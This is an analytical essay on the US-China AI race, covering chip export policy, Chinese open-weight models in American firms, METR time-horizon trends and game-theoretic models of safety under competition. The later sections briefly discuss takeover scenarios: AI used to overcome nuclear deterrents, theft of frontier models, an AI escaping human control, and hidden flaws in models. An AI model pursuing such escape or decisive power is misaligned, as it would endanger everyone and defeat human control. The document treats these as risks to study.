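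Abiri's account of Chinese policy partly supports Sacks. China does regulate AI, so "Obviously not" was too strong. But the final version of its 2023 rules dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage.

The length of the delay, d, matters more than who is right in principle. A two-week test would use up an eighth of a four-month lead, a small loss if the test has a fair chance of catching a serious danger. A nine-month review would use up more than the whole lead, so its supporters would need either a similar Chinese rule or a good reason to accept losing the lead. Cruz and Johnson treated such different rules as though they would cause the same delay, and gave no estimate in weeks for any of them.

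### Selling chips or withholding them

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times since the start of 2025.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
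| July 2025 | It agrees to allow H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China if the government receives 25% | Looser |
| January 2026 | Commerce begins to consider H200 licences case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter |

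In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the main argument for selling chips to China. He said China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, so America should stay one step ahead and sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Quartz). On this view, a ban would only bring Chinese substitutes sooner.

The plan required China to cooperate, but announcing the aim of making China dependent gave Beijing an obvious reason to refuse, and it did. Chinese officials reportedly found Lutnick's remark insulting, and Beijing tightened restrictions on the H20, according to TechRadar. In December 2025, days after Trump agreed to H200 sales, Sacks said that China was "rejecting" that chip too (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). In late February 2026, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had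 not yet sold any H200s in China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

Opponents of selling chips to China also base their case on the narrow lead. Senator Elissa Slotkin (2025) wrote to Lutnick that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the two countries' armed forces, and compared the sales to giving the Soviet Union nuclear material. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. Croucher adds that chips will become more valuable as AI does more of the research that improves AI, and that this makes even limited sales harder to justify.

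The two sides disagree most about what China would do without American chips. If it could soon make enough good chips itself, selling it American ones would help it little and would earn money for American companies. If it couldn't, each sale would help Chinese labs a great deal. Huawei makes about 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, which supports the opponents of selling. Chinese labs would probably use imported chips in addition to Huawei's, not in place of them.

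That August, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) suggested a compromise in which American companies could sell chips slightly better than the best China makes in quantity, while Washington held China's total AI compute to 10% of America's. The cap is essential because enough slightly better chips would still add up to a great deal of compute. It would also be hard to define. Epoch AI estimates that chips located in China already provide about 14% as much compute as those in the United States, but that Chinese companies own about 7% as much compute as the five largest American owners.

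The administration chose a much looser limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets a company send China up to half as many chips of a given model as it has sold for use in the United States. The company must also show that the exports won't delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security).

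The same rule still treated Chinese companies' data centres abroad more strictly than those in China. Officials would consider a Chinese company's request for H200s on its merits if the site was in Shanghai, but would normally refuse if it was in Malaysia. In early 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found "mixed signals" in the combination of H200 sales and Congress's growing interest in restricting remote access.

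In November the administration further restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, far fewer than a lab needs to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on physical shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

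The 25% payment gives the government a reason to allow sales that is unrelated to the lead, since the Treasury earns more if China buys more. The payment may also be illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that the law forbids fees in connection with export licences and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration collects the money as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. Chipmakers have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licences if they won. One bill would forbid such licences without congressional approval.

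On the evidence so far, the case against chip sales is stronger. Chinese labs are short of compute, and Beijing's refusals have undercut the hope that China would stay dependent on American chips. But Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite more than three years of controls, so withholding chips doesn't guarantee a long lead. Nobody knows how large the lead would be without the controls.

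### Chinese models in American companies

Washington also worries about American dependence on Chinese AI. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), accuses Beijing of the strategy Lutnick had recommended for American chips.

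In a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen also say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas such as hacking. Their main example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which reportedly rivalled Mythos Preview at hacking after five months, only slightly less than the six months they reject. The bigger change is that anyone can now download a model with dangerous hacking ability.

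Airbnb said it uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash said it has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

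The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees agree that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it if Beijing cuts off new versions, whereas a company that relies on foreign chips has to keep buying them. But a model could have hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss, and the chairmen point out that modified and renamed copies are harder to trace than a radio on a phone mast.

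The proposals are narrower than the title of the press release might suggest. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, keeping records of which models a product contains, and building American open-weight alternatives. A ban on Chinese models in a power grid's control system is easy to defend because a hidden flaw there could do enormous damage, but a ban on using the same models to summarise customer complaints would need much better evidence of harm.

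Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) warned that such curbs would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts have an interest in saying so, but the chairmen concede that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. Restrictions at home would also not stop criminals or foreign governments from using Chinese models against American targets.

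### Data centres and power

Members of Congress also used competition with China to argue for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $53 billion for the American chip industry. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that failing to meet AI's energy needs "presents serious risks to America's technological leadership", as Abiri records. That July, Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres.

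Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out state support. American AI companies can already raise large sums but have more trouble securing power and permits on their own, so the case for public action on power and permits is better than the case for subsidies.

More compute might also lengthen the lead by less than its supporters hope. If a leading lab's compute grows fourfold a year, doubling America's compute advantage over China would put China another six months behind in compute. But a tenfold advantage, worth about 20 months, has so far put American models only about four months ahead. If that ratio held, the extra six months would add little more than one month to the lead in models.

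Jensen Huang estimates that an American data centre takes about three years to build. At that pace, a project approved at the end of 2026 would open in late 2029, too late to protect today's four-month lead. The case for building it therefore has to rest on a forecast of the competition in 2029.

### The missile gap

The United States has based policy on a mistaken estimate of a gap before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy attacked the government over the "missile gap" and won the presidency in 1960.

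The missile gap was in America's favour. After spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new estimate in September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The real number was about four, less than a hundredth of the 1958 forecast for 1961, while the United States had several dozen missiles in place.

Part of the mistake was to treat what the Soviet Union could build as a guide to what it would build. Lutnick's claim that China is "more than capable" of making its own chips could lead to the same mistake, because a country that can make a good chip doesn't necessarily have millions of them. Self-interest played a part in both cases. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, tended to give higher estimates of Soviet strength than the Army and Navy did.

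The Kennedy administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. It had other reasons, including protecting its forces from a surprise attack. Even so, a programme that starts because of a perceived gap can continue after the gap is disproved, and the same could happen with data centres or export rules.

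The comparison fails in several ways. In 1958 Americans thought they were behind in missiles when they were ahead, whereas nearly everyone now agrees that American models lead and argues about whether the lead is one month or eight. The Soviet Union hid its missiles, while anyone can test a Chinese model on the day it comes out, although unreleased models are a closer parallel. American missiles also did not help Soviet engineers build their own, but Chinese developers can learn from an American model as soon as they can use it, so building faster may also help China catch up.

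## When could a lead of a few months be decisive?

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves. A country eight months behind has nearly everything the leader has if models change little from year to year. But if they change a great deal every few weeks, it could have a helpful assistant while the leader has a system that outperforms every human expert.

### What a month is worth

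The best-known measure of this speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is how long the task takes skilled people, so a model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes an expert an hour.

In March 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months by November, using a harder set of mostly software tasks.

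If the horizon doubles every D months, a lead of L months means that the leader's models can complete tasks

2^(L/D)

times as long as the follower's. The table applies this to the four-month lead in public models and to a lead of eight months. Eight months is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and also roughly what the public lead becomes if unreleased models double it.

| Doubling time | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead |
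|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, March 2025) | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 4.3 months (METR, January 2026) | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 1 month (hypothetical) | 16 times | 256 times |

The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. At the latest pace, a country eight months behind would have models with a horizon of just under six hours. The leader's AI could then take on jobs that last more than three working days, while the follower's would be limited to jobs that can be done within one.

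These factors describe METR's tests fairly reliably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%. A 10% error would put the factor for eight months between 4.1 and 5.5. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects every model equally cancels out of the ratio between two models' horizons.

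But equal factors do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models have hardly more trouble with tasks that take people 30 minutes than with tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length, so the factors mean more for the models of 2026 than they did for earlier ones.

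Horizons measured in everyday work are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Naam acknowledges possible objections, including that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks might have been impossible. But if task lengths are growing more slowly in real work than in tests, an eight-month lead gives users less than a 4.7-fold increase in the length of tasks the models can complete.

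### How a small lead could become decisive

Even a factor of 4.7 would not let one country dictate to another. The argument that a lead of a few months could be decisive depends on a period of much faster progress, which has not happened yet.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared the time needed to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence with the leading project's head start over the next one. If the jump takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. A lead of a few months matters most between these extremes, when the jump takes about a year.

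Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his conclusion that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in his essay on DeepSeek that a temporary lead could become a "durable advantage". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, turns the idea into a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within a year.

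The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress speeds up into an intelligence explosion.
3. The follower can't obtain the leader's methods, and goes through the same acceleration months later.
4. Before the follower catches up, the leader uses its AI to gain overwhelming power, for example by designing new weapons or disabling the follower's defences.

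Suppose the leader makes ten years of ordinary progress in six months. A rival that started eight months behind would not yet have begun its own acceleration when the leader finished, so it would end up more than ten years of ordinary progress behind. A rival that started four months behind would end up nearly seven years behind.

Amadori and colleagues write that supporters of the argument believe the gap could then only grow. The gap in capability does grow for as long as progress keeps accelerating. But a follower on the same path still reaches each level eight months after the leader, and once progress slows, its AI becomes nearly as good again. The leader gets a window of about eight months, perhaps longer if the follower has fewer chips. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that window to stop the follower or keep it behind.

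Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the race framing, sets out similar assumptions and still finds it plausible that AI will at some point allow a lasting advantage. He and the supporters differ mainly over whether anyone should plan on one. Both sides must also assume that the leader can control the AI it builds, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would give no country an advantage.

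### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The first step has become much more credible in the past year. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which drew on unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, estimates that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI itself probably caused most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026). At twice the old pace, an eight-month lead is equivalent to 16 months of earlier progress.

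METR's result surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI.

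A doubled pace is still far from ten years of progress in six months. Getting there would require each improvement to make the next one come sooner. A simple model shows when that happens. Let software quality be the amount of AI ability that a lab gets from a fixed stock of chips. Suppose quality doubles r times whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles, and the pace of research doubles a times whenever quality doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes

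2^(1/r − a)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5 and a = 1, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last, and after ten of them a doubling takes only a tenth as long as at the start. That is an intelligence explosion. With r = 1.5 and a = 0.5, each doubling takes 12% longer, and the acceleration dies out.

The value of *a* depends on how much AI researchers can achieve without more chips. It will be low if they must test every idea in a large training run, because even a million brilliant researchers will then spend much of their time waiting for computers. It will be higher if they can choose better experiments and learn from small ones. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. But outsiders can't check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR considered most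 informative.

Other findings give reasons for doubt. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where models can be trained automatically because a computer can check their answers. The choice of a promising research direction is much harder to check, and a lab that automates everything else will still have to wait for people to choose.

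Forecasts made in November 2026 reflect this disagreement.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | One in three chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Superintelligence by 2030 |
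| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | 10–20% chance of an explosion from software alone within three years; full automation around 2040 |

Erdil gave his figures in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of the explosion at over 50%. Erdil accepted that better AI could use a fixed stock of chips more efficiently, but doubted that the feedback would continue through many tenfold improvements. Christiano's estimate comes from Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, and Patel's own from Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*.

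The AI Futures Project's record gives some reason to discount its dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. But their November estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was five months ahead of the scenario. The evidence supports a substantial acceleration at one company but does not yet show whether that acceleration will lead to further acceleration.

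### Can the leader keep its methods secret?

An intelligence explosion inside one company's data centres would be hard to copy, because the company might not release any models for a rival to distil. Anthropic already guards its research closely. It told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Theft is a bigger threat to the lead than imitation. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and might even steal the model itself. Christiano warns that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets. The scholars that Rendall and colleagues cite argue that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

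A stolen model would not make the two sides equal, because the thief needs compute to run it. Suppose an American company can run a million copies of its AI researcher. A Chinese rival with a tenth of the compute could run 100,000 copies of the same model, and those copies would have fewer chips for experiments. A stolen training recipe would help even less at first, because the rival would have to train the model itself, and a three-month delay is long during an intelligence explosion. The thief would also have to keep stealing, because the leader's next model might appear within weeks.

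Theft could therefore greatly shrink a lead worth ten years of ordinary progress, but China would still be short of chips. An American government that expected an intelligence explosion would have more reason to protect the companies' secrets than to extend the public lead by a month.

### From better AI to power over a rival

The last step has the least support. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even the best ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. If the window lasts eight months and the leader needs two years to build its weapons, the follower will have caught up in AI before the weapons are ready.

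Aschenbrenner argues that AI would speed up production too. He imagines robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and an advantage that is decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". But ordinary factories would have to make the equipment for the first robot factories, and nobody has shown that this could happen within a few months. Hacking is a faster route, because an AI can use a new attack without building anything.

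An attacker could try to escape nuclear retaliation by destroying all the enemy's weapons in a surprise strike or by shooting down whatever the enemy launched. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks that neither method would overcome a well-prepared nuclear power. Either method would have to work almost perfectly the first time, and the attacker could not rehearse it against the real enemy. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep their controls off computer networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a country with an enormous economic and military advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

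The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) disagrees with Fearon, noting that military planners have long considered attacks meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. A deeper objection is that people can't foresee what a superintelligence would invent. Rendall and colleagues compare the problem to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

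That objection is fair for a superintelligence with years to act, but weaker for one with eight months. Finding or destroying submarines hidden in the ocean would take sensors or weapons that somebody has to build and deploy. The leader would also have to trust an untested plan enough to risk its own cities. Fearon's argument makes a decisive advantage over China unlikely within a few months, though it does not rule one out.

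A small lead could still be dangerous even if he is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its deterrent might attack first. LawAI, a research institute, concludes that the winner of the race won't rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that everyone is in danger if AGI undermines it, whoever wins.

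### If what counts is diffusion

Some scholars reject the idea of a decisive moment. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that has many uses but brings its benefits only after years of other changes. On this view, national power depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses history to argue that spreading new technologies through an economy matters more for economic power than leading in their invention. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in the chemical industry, the most advanced of its day. Yet the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardised production through American industry. America had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could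 use the new methods. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so his theory does not simply favour the country behind at the frontier.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that use those methods, and people's adoption of those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric motors. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models struggled with open-ended tasks in METR's new tests.

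On this view, a lead of a few months would be small. Suppose a country takes 20 years to adopt AI fully, at a steady rate. An eight-month head start then gives it a lead of about 3% of full adoption. A rival that starts eight months later but needs only 15 years will overtake it two years and eight months after the first country began. A government that believes this should care more about training workers and connecting power stations than about which country has the best model at a given moment.

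Every general-purpose technology so far has fit the diffusion view, but none of them could improve itself. Factory owners who were slow to adopt electricity around 1900 did not hold up research on it. AI companies likewise do not have to wait for the rest of the economy, because they are the first users of their own models. The diffusion view is therefore strongest for economic growth and most military power, which depend on people and institutions changing, and weaker for AI research and hacking, where very few have to change.

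### What an eight-month lead is worth

A lead of a few months would be decisive only if every step of the argument held, so the probabilities of the steps have to be multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that after an explosion began, the leader had an even chance of keeping its methods secret and then an even chance of turning its AI into power in time. With Erdil's 10–20% for an explosion, the chance of a decisive lead within three years would be 2.5–5%. With Kokotajlo's figure of over 50%, it would be over 12.5%. Given the stakes, those chances are high enough for governments to take seriously. But even with Kokotajlo's figure, a lead of a few months would probably not be decisive.

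| Assumption | Value of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|
| Power depends on diffusion over 20 years | A 3% head start, which a faster adopter soon overcomes |
| Task length doubles every 7 months | Tasks 2.2 times as long |
| Task length doubles every 3.6 months | Tasks 4.7 times as long |
| Intelligence explosion, but the rival steals the leader's models | Mainly the advantage of having more chips |
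| Intelligence explosion, methods stay secret, nuclear deterrents survive | About ten years of ordinary progress for several months, without the power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival |
| Intelligence explosion, methods stay secret, AI quickly overcomes deterrents | Possibly a decisive advantage, if the leader can control its AI |

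## Does close competition make developers less careful?

A lead in AI is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. Precautions take time, and a developer with a rival close behind may decide to skip them. Since 2013, researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice. In all of them, developers take more risks the more they mind losing to each other. A close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader in some of the models, but not in others.

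### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

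| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and its AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A disaster hurts every team equally, so a team that cuts corners endangers itself too.

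Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The runner-up then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the runner-up can expect (1 − e)s. It is indifferent between the two when

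s − Δ = (1 − e)s

which gives

s = Δ/e

The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues report. If the leader took any more care than this, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. The runner-up never wins this race, but its threat to overtake limits how careful the leader can be.

### What a four-month lead would buy

Suppose complete precautions would take a developer 12 months. A four-month lead is a third of that, so Δ = 1/3. With e = 1, the leader can reach a safety level of only 1/3, and the chance of disaster is two in three. If the lead falls to two months, the safety level halves to 1/6.

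| Lead | Safety if e = 1 | Safety if e = 0.5 | Safety if e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 months | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 months | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 8 months | 67% | 100% | 100% |

When e = 1, the leader takes precautions that slow it by exactly the size of its lead. When e = 0.5, it can take precautions that slow it by twice its lead, because the runner-up would rather see a careful rival succeed than win with a much more dangerous AI.

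These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how long complete precautions would take, or whether they are possible. The model also assumes that every month of precautions reduces the danger by the same amount. If the first month of testing catches most of the serious problems, even a short lead could reduce the danger a good deal.

The formula is more useful for comparing remedies. If complete precautions take M months and the lead is L months, then s = L/(e × M), with a maximum of 1. Halving the time precautions take therefore helps as much as doubling the lead. If complete precautions took four months instead of 12, a four-month lead would be enough for complete safety, even between bitter enemies.

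### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger across many possible races, assuming that each team's capability was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Teams gain little by cutting corners when μ is large, because capability usually decides the race. When μ is close to zero, the outcome depends entirely on cutting corners, and no team takes any precautions.

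The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger. When everyone's capability is public, this happens because the top two teams tend to be closer together in a larger field. If complete precautions take 12 months, the average gap between the top two in this example is eight months with two teams and four months with five. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

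The researchers were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. A team that knows nothing about its position in a two-team race has an even chance of winning, so cutting corners may add risk to an AI that it would have built first anyway. A team that knows a rival is just behind can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity is low and ability matters little. But the model suggests that fierce rivals would be safer if nobody measured the gap between them, which would be a reason not to publish estimates of China's lag, as CAISI, Epoch AI and others do.

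### When the faster team can lose

That conclusion depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped it. In their model of two countries, the probability that country i beats country j is

1/(1 + exp(−m × (k_i − k_j)))

where k is a country's capability minus its safety, as before, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. As m grows, the outcome approaches the older model's certainty. Take again a four-month advantage when complete precautions cost 12 months. It gives the leader a 58% chance of winning if m is 1, 88% if m is 6, and 97% if m is 10.

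More decisive races, in which luck mattered less, were usually more dangerous, because a country gains little by cutting corners if luck will probably decide the winner. Countries that learned they were far apart competed less, while those that learned they were close cut their precautions drastically. In the main simulation, with high enmity, public information became more dangerous than private information only when m, the measure of decisiveness, was above about 6.

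So in that simulation, publishing the gap does harm only if a four-month advantage gives its holder a nearly 90% chance of winning. The evidence about decisive leads indicates that this is too high for the race as it stood in 2026. CAISI's estimates therefore probably do more good than harm at present, particularly when they correct a belief that China is only days behind. This could change if an intelligence explosion were under way and both governments knew it.

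The more decisive people who want to race believe a small lead to be, the more dangerous they should expect a close race to be. A technology that lets the winner dominate the loser also makes losing worse, which raises e. So someone who thinks a four-month lead could settle the future of the world can't also assume that both sides will test their AI patiently.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work and could forecast when it would be ready. The United States spent heavily on building it and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion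 might ignite the atmosphere. The space race is their example of close rivals who know their relative positions. Two months after Sputnik, an American satellite launch failed, and the first American success followed in January 1958. The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases illustrate it but don't confirm it.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a trailing AI company can have a serious accident too. In an extension where the loser's tests add to the danger, both countries become less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. In another extension, a government that minds disasters less than others do takes more risks, and its rival then becomes less careful too. The researchers suggest that autocracies may mind disasters less, but their evidence concerns casualties in war and may not carry over to AI.

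### Why closer is not always worse

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reverses part of the result with a different model, in which countries learn about a technology over time and must decide whether to deploy it before they understand its risks. If enmity is moderate, or the country behind is not very capable, that country waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up. If enmity is high and the country is not far behind, it deploys a technology it barely understands. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the country no longer has to take that risk to have a chance of winning.

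The models differ because Armstrong and colleagues never let the weaker team win, so its recklessness is only a threat to the leader. In the later model, the country behind can deploy its dangerous technology and may succeed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises that work as showing the particular dangers of closely matched competitors, but that is only half of its findings.

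China has capable labs a few months behind, so how the model applies to it depends on enmity, or how much Beijing would mind an American victory. If Beijing considered that almost as bad as a disaster, a longer American lead could make Chinese developers more reckless, which would weaken the safety case for extending the lead with export controls. If Beijing minded losing much less, a longer lead would probably make the race safer. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which supports the second case.

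Stafford and colleagues also found that research on safety can increase the total danger, because people take more risks when a risky action becomes safer. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that deploying a powerful system now would raise a country's chance of winning from 25% to 75%, and that losing is 40% as bad as a disaster. If the country waits, its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If it deploys a system that has a probability d of causing a disaster, its expected loss is

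d + (1 − d) × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 + 0.90d

The country does better to deploy its system when the risk of disaster, d, is below about 22%. At a 30% risk, it waits, so its system poses no danger. If researchers then halve the risk to 15%, the country deploys, and the danger from its system rises from zero to 15%. The research improves safety only if it continues until the system is very safe, or if the country would have deployed anyway.

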